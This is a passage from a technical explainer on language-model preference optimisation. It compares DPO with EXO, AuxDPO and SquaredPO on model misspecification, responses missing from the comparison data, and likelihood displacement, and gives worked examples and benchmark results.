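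The runs with a reward model give the fairer test, because DPO and EXO then have the same targets, and EXO does better in every comparison. The direction of the fit probably doesn't fully explain this, because PPO also makes a reverse fit, yet it does worse than EXO throughout, and worse than DPO with a reward model in one of the dialogue comparisons. EXO and DPO also used the same settings in these runs, which may have suited one better than the other.

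In another test, on film reviews with a known reward, DPO improved when K rose to 4 but got worse at 8, while EXO levelled off. Ji and colleagues attribute DPO's decline to the forward fit, which spreads probability over the regions between good responses. With a 6-billion-parameter model on a broader set of instructions, EXO beat its closest competitor by 10 percentage points according to GPT-4 and by 5 according to human judges.

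### When the model can't represent the optimum

The inversion assumes that the policy can take any form. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so the true reward may not match the implied reward of any policy the network can express. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest implied reward it can, and that closeness depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

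The paper's example has three responses, whose rewards are equivalent to (1, 2, 0). The reference policy gives them equal probability. The model has one parameter, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1), so it can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely.

If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO learns that the first is better and raises θ. At β = 5 the policy becomes about (0.40, 0.27, 0.33), which makes the best response the least likely and lowers the average reward from 1 to 0.94. Maximising the penalised reward directly gives (0.30, 0.37, 0.33) and an average reward of 1.04. If most comparisons were between the first and second responses, DPO would also move the policy in the right direction.

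This failure occurs even with unlimited data, exact optimisation and a reference that covers every response equally. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward avoids it because the objective includes the reward of every response the policy gives, whereas the DPO loss depends only on the pairs in its data.

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implied reward of each response in the data. A penalty pushes these numbers towards combinations that wouldn't change the policy that reinforcement learning would find, at least near the reference. The numbers can account for the part of the true reward that the network can't express.

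Training on general preference data raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. With training data from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. The gains fit the theory, but they don't show how much of DPO's shortfall comes from the network's limits, because AuxDPO's extra numbers could also compensate for mistaken labels.

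### Responses missing from the comparisons

Even with a fully flexible model, the loss doesn't determine the whole policy if the comparisons leave out important responses. Suppose the data for the running example compare only A and B. At β = 0.5, minimising DPO's loss fixes the odds of B against A at 1.36 to 1 but doesn't constrain C's probability. The policies (0.424, 0.576, 0) and (0.004, 0.006, 0.99) therefore have the same loss. The forward version doesn't constrain C's probability either, but its odds between A and B depend on that probability.

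Pipano and colleagues prove more generally that the loss for a given f is the same whether the original penalty covers all responses or only those in the data. In the second case, nothing keeps the policy close to the reference on other responses. Reinforcement learning instead samples responses from the policy and applies the penalty to them.

*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) argues that DPO needs the global coverage condition described earlier, applied to every policy the model can express. Gopalan and colleagues describe that paper's counterexample, in which the implied reward is close to the true one but the corresponding policy is far from the reference. They add that it is unclear whether DPO would ever produce that policy. Their own three-response example satisfies global coverage, so coverage isn't enough by itself.

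During DPO training, the preferred response can become less likely along with the rejected one, which is called likelihood displacement. The loss can still decrease as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. *Unintentional Unalignment (2024)* found that the lost probability can go to responses with the opposite meaning, so training a model to refuse unsafe requests can make it refuse less often. The risk is greatest when the model's internal representations of the two responses are similar. Removing such pairs from the data prevented the problem.

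Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries with β = 0.01. Some preferred responses had become less likely after one pass through the data. Under DPO, the likelihood of 99.6% of these responses kept falling in each of the next three passes, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the reference model's.

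| Passes through the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline, but it barely improved on the reference, so this is better evidence of stability than of successful training.

Their explanation for SquaredPO's stability is less convincing than the measurements, because it depends on how we write f. They propose that f resists displacement only if its minimum is at w = 1 or above, and DPO's w log w has its minimum at 0.37. But w log w − w + 1 defines the same divergence and gives the same DPO loss, and its minimum is at 1. A likelier reason for the stability is that SquaredPO's implied reward drops steeply when a response becomes rare, so a small further fall in the rejected response's probability is enough to fit the preference.
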